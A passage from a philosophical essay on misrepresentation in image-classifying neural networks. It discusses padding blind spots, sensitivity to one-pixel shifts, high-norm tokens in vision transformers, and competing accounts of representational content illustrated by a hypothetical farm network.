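For a network with five such layers, the width and height have to be one more than a multiple of 32. The usual ImageNet size, 224 pixels, is one pixel too small. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers on 225-pixel images, with no extra information in the added pixels, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. No account of what the classifiers had misrepresented seems likely to have led to this repair.

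For some purposes, a statistical description of the blind spot works as well as a mechanistic one. Alsallakh and colleagues also mapped the detector's score for a light at every position, which requires no knowledge of padding. The map is enough to predict where the detector will miss lights, but not to identify which changes to the network would help.

### One pixel to the side

If a camera turns very slightly, its picture shifts by a pixel, losing a column of pixels at one side and gaining a new one at the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether such shifts change a network's label or its representation of the picture. To test the representation, they used the network's activations to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether the shifted picture had the same match. The table shows how often at least one one-pixel shift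 changed the result. AFC is a network designed to resist shifts.

| Model | Label changes | Most similar picture changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The last column probably overstates the problem. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, two may be almost equally similar to the original, and a tiny change in the activations could swap their order without affecting anything that matters. The label is a better guide to errors, and a *random* one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label only 2.4% of the time.

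Shifman and Weiss relate these changes to sampling theory. Networks shrink their layers by summarising neighbouring activations, and the summary can depend on where the boundaries between neighbours fall. Suppose that a layer keeps the larger activation from each pair, and a later layer takes the average:

| Shift | Activations | Larger of each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0.25 |
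| One position | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0.5 |
| Two positions | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.25 |

The same pattern of activity gives a different average when it moves by one position, but not when it moves by two. This predicts that a larger shift can do less harm than a smaller one. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports this effect in VGG networks, whose accuracy recovered when the shift was an exact multiple of the summary's width. Someone who knew only that the network had misrepresented the object would have no reason to expect this. A graph of accuracy against shift would also show the pattern, but the mechanism further predicts that summaries of three activations should make it repeat every three pixels.

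*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer designed to avoid aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely. After a random shift, 99.2% of its labels stayed the same, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary version, and accuracy was almost the same. However, in this test the pixels that left one side of the picture came back on the other. AFC is immune to such shifts, but Shifman and Weiss could still change which picture it ranked as most similar about 10% of the time with realistic shifts, which bring in new pixels.

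Shifman and Weiss's own repair doesn't change the network. It scores every possible crop of a photograph and gives the network only the highest-scoring one. Two photographs that differ by a small shift share most of their crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. The repair works even when the scoring rule uses no information about what is in the photograph. With a rule based on a random filter, one-pixel shifts could change which picture DINOv2 ranked as most similar in only 5.3% of cases, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

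### Tokens that do not describe their patches

A vision transformer computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of an image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few tokens have an unusually large norm, or vector length. These tokens mostly occur in plain areas of background, and the model uses them for internal computations. They trained models with extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any part of the image, so that the models could use these for such computations instead of the patch tokens.

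Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, trained simple classifiers to identify ImageNet classes from a single DINOv2 token. The classifiers were right 73.3% of the time with the token for a patch in the centre of the picture, and 84.5% of the time with a high-norm token. A classifier could therefore identify an animal more accurately from a high-norm token for a patch of empty sky than from a token for the animal itself.

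The model apparently uses that token to store information about the whole picture, and the token may be accurate when read that way. If its target were the patch of sky, it would misrepresent the patch badly. Problems arise when another program treats every token as a description of its own patch. One such program, which locates objects using a model's features, found the right place in only 32.2% of one set of photographs when it used DINOv2.

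Jiang and colleagues traced the high norms in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. By copying these neurons' highest activation to a new position and setting their activations elsewhere to zero, they could move the high-norm tokens anywhere, even into the shape of a heart. They then added an empty token to the input and moved the high norms there, without any retraining. In DINOv2, the same method raised the success of the object-locating program from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% for a model trained with registers. (It hardly helped the program with OpenCLIP.)

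The mechanism also led to another repair. High-norm tokens lose the information about their patches, so moving them onto written words should hide the words from later layers. Jiang and colleagues tried this on photographs with misleading text, and the rate at which the text changed CLIP's answer fell from 50.5% to 7.5%.

Simply switching off the neurons made OpenCLIP about 20% worse at recognising ImageNet classes. They are important, but their role is to create high-norm tokens, whatever the image shows. Jiang and colleagues conclude that "not all neurons have a feature-related role", and that comparing neurons' activations with features of images could not reveal this other kind of role.

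In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on high-norm tokens from a small DINOv2 model and found features mostly associated with textures and backgrounds. But removing the five most active features changed the model's later representations by only 0.31%. On Harding's criteria, the tokens carry information about texture, but there is little evidence that the model uses it.

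The same experiment on register tokens gives another reason not to rely on the names given to features. The features of these tokens seemed to concern objects, and removing the five most active ones reduced the similarity of the later representations to the originals by 48%. Removing the five least active ones reduced it by 47%, so it made little difference which features were missing. These results come from one layer of one small model. Varma and colleagues also selected the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, which can be done in any model, whether or not those norms are unusual. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports no high-norm outliers in a somewhat larger DINOv2 model, but does report them in small models of other families.

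Content may still help explain why training produces high-norm tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that transformers learn to use irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image, partly because their training signal is coarse. When they reduced the influence of such patches on the token that summarises the image, performance improved on 12 benchmarks. Their account concerns why models learn this behaviour, so it is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' account of how a trained model produces it.

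### Testing what content adds

Errors with different mechanisms can have the same content. Suppose a second farm network has no unit for patches and recognises cows by their horns, which are also hard to see at dusk. It too represents the cow by the fence as a horse. Grouping the two errors is useful to a farmer choosing between the networks, but the statistical description groups them as well, because both networks output "horse". The grouping can also be misleading, since reflective paint on the cow's patches would correct the first network's error but not the second's.

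The content description predicts more than the shared label does when a network uses the same state for more than one task. If both networks also use their horse states to count the horses in a picture, both should include the cow in the count, which an error rate for labels doesn't predict.

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin uses adversarial images that fool several classifiers in the same way as a real example of errors shared across mechanisms. The classifiers can differ in design and weights, so Facchin argues that no list of the numbers in each network would reveal what their errors have in common.

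A mechanistic description can be more abstract than a list of weights. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks usually transferred when the networks arranged their classes in the same way, and rarely when the arrangements differed. This arrangement of directions is a mechanistic fact that networks with different weights can share. Such errors can therefore be grouped by mechanism as well as by content.

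A content description also relates an error to the scene, which a description of the activations alone can't do. When the traffic-light detector's input is blank, its answer of "background" is correct everywhere, including in the blind spot. When there is a light in the blind spot, the padding produces the same lines, but the answer is wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what was in front of the camera. A label with the light's true position provides that information, so a statistical description can also distinguish them, without requiring any state inside the detector to be about the light.

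Content descriptions are more useful for working out what a correct state would have been. Vo and colleagues knew that a correct state would have represented the fifth leg, so they knew which difference to probe for. They found it in the image encoder, so a better encoder was unlikely to help much. The error rate could not have shown this, and neither could a full record of the activations until someone had decided which difference mattered. But it makes no sense to ask what Jiang and colleagues' neurons *should* have represented in a particular picture, because their function isn't to represent things in pictures.

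### Does misrepresentation explain failure?

Shea holds that representations explain how a system performs a task when its internal states have useful relations to the world and interact in ways that exploit those relations. This applies to deep neural networks as well as brains. In the farm network, H's correct representation of horses explains why the network labels them correctly, and its misrepresentation of the dusk cow explains why the network mislabels that cow.

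Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, assigns content to patterns across a whole layer, because training fits a network to its task at that level. Individual units compute the same kind of sum whatever the image shows. Shea can therefore agree that padding explains the blind spot without assigning content to the padding's zeros.

Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that science doesn't explain successes and failures as such. Meteorologists explain why hurricanes and sunny days occur, not why hurricanes are bad and sunny days are good. Similarly, cognitive scientists explain why people behave in one way rather than another, and much of this behaviour is neither a success nor a failure. For instance, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name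 furniture. The explanation may well involve representations, but it is unclear what task the person has succeeded or failed at.

Rupert considers two replies on Shea's behalf. Success could depend on a person's goals, but goals already have content, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Or success could depend on the mathematical function the brain computes, since a function has right and wrong outputs. Rupert doubts that brains compute functions precisely enough for this to work in general.

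The objection is weaker for classifiers. Training changes the weights according to how well the outputs match the labels, so past success is one of the causes of the network's present behaviour, not just a description someone adds afterwards. Still, once the weights are frozen, they and the photograph determine the output. The history of H can explain why the weights have their values, but it can't improve the predictions of someone who already knows the weights.

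### Content as a gloss on the computation

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, concludes that the computation does the explaining. One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision, which computes

$$\nabla^2 G * I$$

Here $I$ is the pattern of light on the retina, $G$ is a bell-shaped function that smooths it, and $\nabla^2$ measures how the brightness changes from place to place. The filter would compute this function anywhere, even as part of a system for hearing. In normal surroundings, the result helps an animal find the edges of objects, so theorists say states of the visual system represent edges. Egan calls this description an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability theorists wanted to explain.

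In dim light, the system may respond to a shadow as if it were an edge. The mechanism still computes its usual function, but that is no longer enough to see where objects end. On Egan's account, it misrepresents the shadow only relative to the task of seeing. The dusk cow is a very similar case, since H computes the same function of B and P in any light and misrepresents the cow only relative to the task of sorting animals.

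Egan also argues that the choice of content depends partly on convenience. She imagines a planet where light behaves differently, so that a mechanism identical to our edge detector responds to shadows and uses them to find objects. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Nothing in nature rules this out, but readers on each planet would find the book harder to follow. The content "horse or cow at dusk" combines two things in the same way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes a similar choice in favoring a simple model with errors over an exact one.

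Facchin objects that the mathematics has no fixed content either. Suppose a device has two possible states, @ and #, and outputs @ only when both of its inputs are @. The device computes "and" if @ means "true", but "or" if @ means "false". Egan accepts that even mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale, because theorists choose functions they already understand. But this concession makes it harder to hold that only the mathematics belongs in the theory. The objection is weaker for a classifier, because its programmers decided which physical states would stand for which numbers.

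Facchin's stronger objection is that adversarial examples came as a surprise even though engineers knew exactly which functions classifiers computed. The proposed explanations also seem to involve content. Ilyas and colleagues appeal to features, and Zhou and Firestone to the difference between looking like something and appearing to be it. If these explanations do involve content, then content must be more than a gloss.

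However, the surprise may show only that nobody had worked out the consequences of the computation, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing who will win from a given position. In addition, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as just a function from images to numbers. They use human judgements of similarity to explain why the network's answer counts as a mistake, which is the purpose of Egan's gloss. This reply works less well for Zhou and Firestone, because their explanation depends on what the network's answer means.

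### Content as a tool for building models

On a third view, scientists can use talk of representation without first finding a special property that all representations share. Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that such talk lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. Someone who finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach might treat its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations. Treating it this way suggests which models to try and shows which parts of the machine should correspond to which parts of the model.

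The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations. Researchers describe one part of it, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the Moon's motion. Richmond thinks this description helps them understand the device whether or not the pin represents the Moon in any deeper sense.

Cummins, whom Richmond quotes, raises the serious objection that a theory using content without explaining it takes out an "explanatory loan" and is ill-founded if nobody can supply the missing explanation. Richmond would answer that the theory needs no such loan, because its claims are about causal structure and researchers can check them. For example, if the machine on the beach gives the wrong output for an "and" operation, the model is wrong, however convenient it was.

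Richmond's view gives sensible results for several of the cases above. Treating the vision-language model's states as representations of legs led to a probe that found the missing information, so the description was useful. Calling the features of high-norm tokens "textures" has not yet helped anyone predict what the model will do. But usefulness depends on who is using the description. "Horse" may be the best content for H when a farmer interprets its output, while "plain coat" may be better when an engineer repairs it. Richmond's view can accept both, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants to know which of them the network really got wrong.

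### Three people look at the dusk cow

An auditor, an engineer and a scientist who examine the network's error will want to know different things:

| Who asks | Question | Description that answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | How often does the network label cows as horses? | Statistical | For 80% of cows at dusk and 1% in daylight |
| Auditor | Is "horse" the wrong label for this cow? | None, until someone chooses a standard | Yes by the designer's aim, but not for a farmer whose barn door should also open for cows at dusk |
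| Engineer | What produced the label? | Mechanistic | Low contrast reduced P to 0.1, so H rose to 0.8 |
| Engineer | How much would P have to improve? | Mechanistic | The label changes to "cow" once P exceeds 0.2 |
| Engineer | Which state should have been different? | Content, then mechanistic | H, if it means "horse", and P is the input to correct |
| Scientist | Would the error affect other tasks? | Content, with a test of each task | It should affect counting horses, if counting uses H |
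| Scientist | Does H represent horses or plain coats? | Content, with experiments | A brown cow in daylight would help to decide |

The auditor's figures come from one farm. Suppose a neighbour wants to use the network only in daylight, when it mislabels just 1% of the cows on that farm, but half of the neighbour's cows are plain brown. The engineer can predict the result from the weights. A brown cow with B = 0.9 and P = 0 gives H an activation of 1.3, which produces a horse score of 2.6, so the network will mislabel about half of the neighbour's herd. A scientist who has concluded that H means "plain coat" will expect the same without doing the calculation. A scientist who has concluded that H means "horse" will have no particular reason to expect it, and may tell the neighbour that the network is safe to use in daylight.
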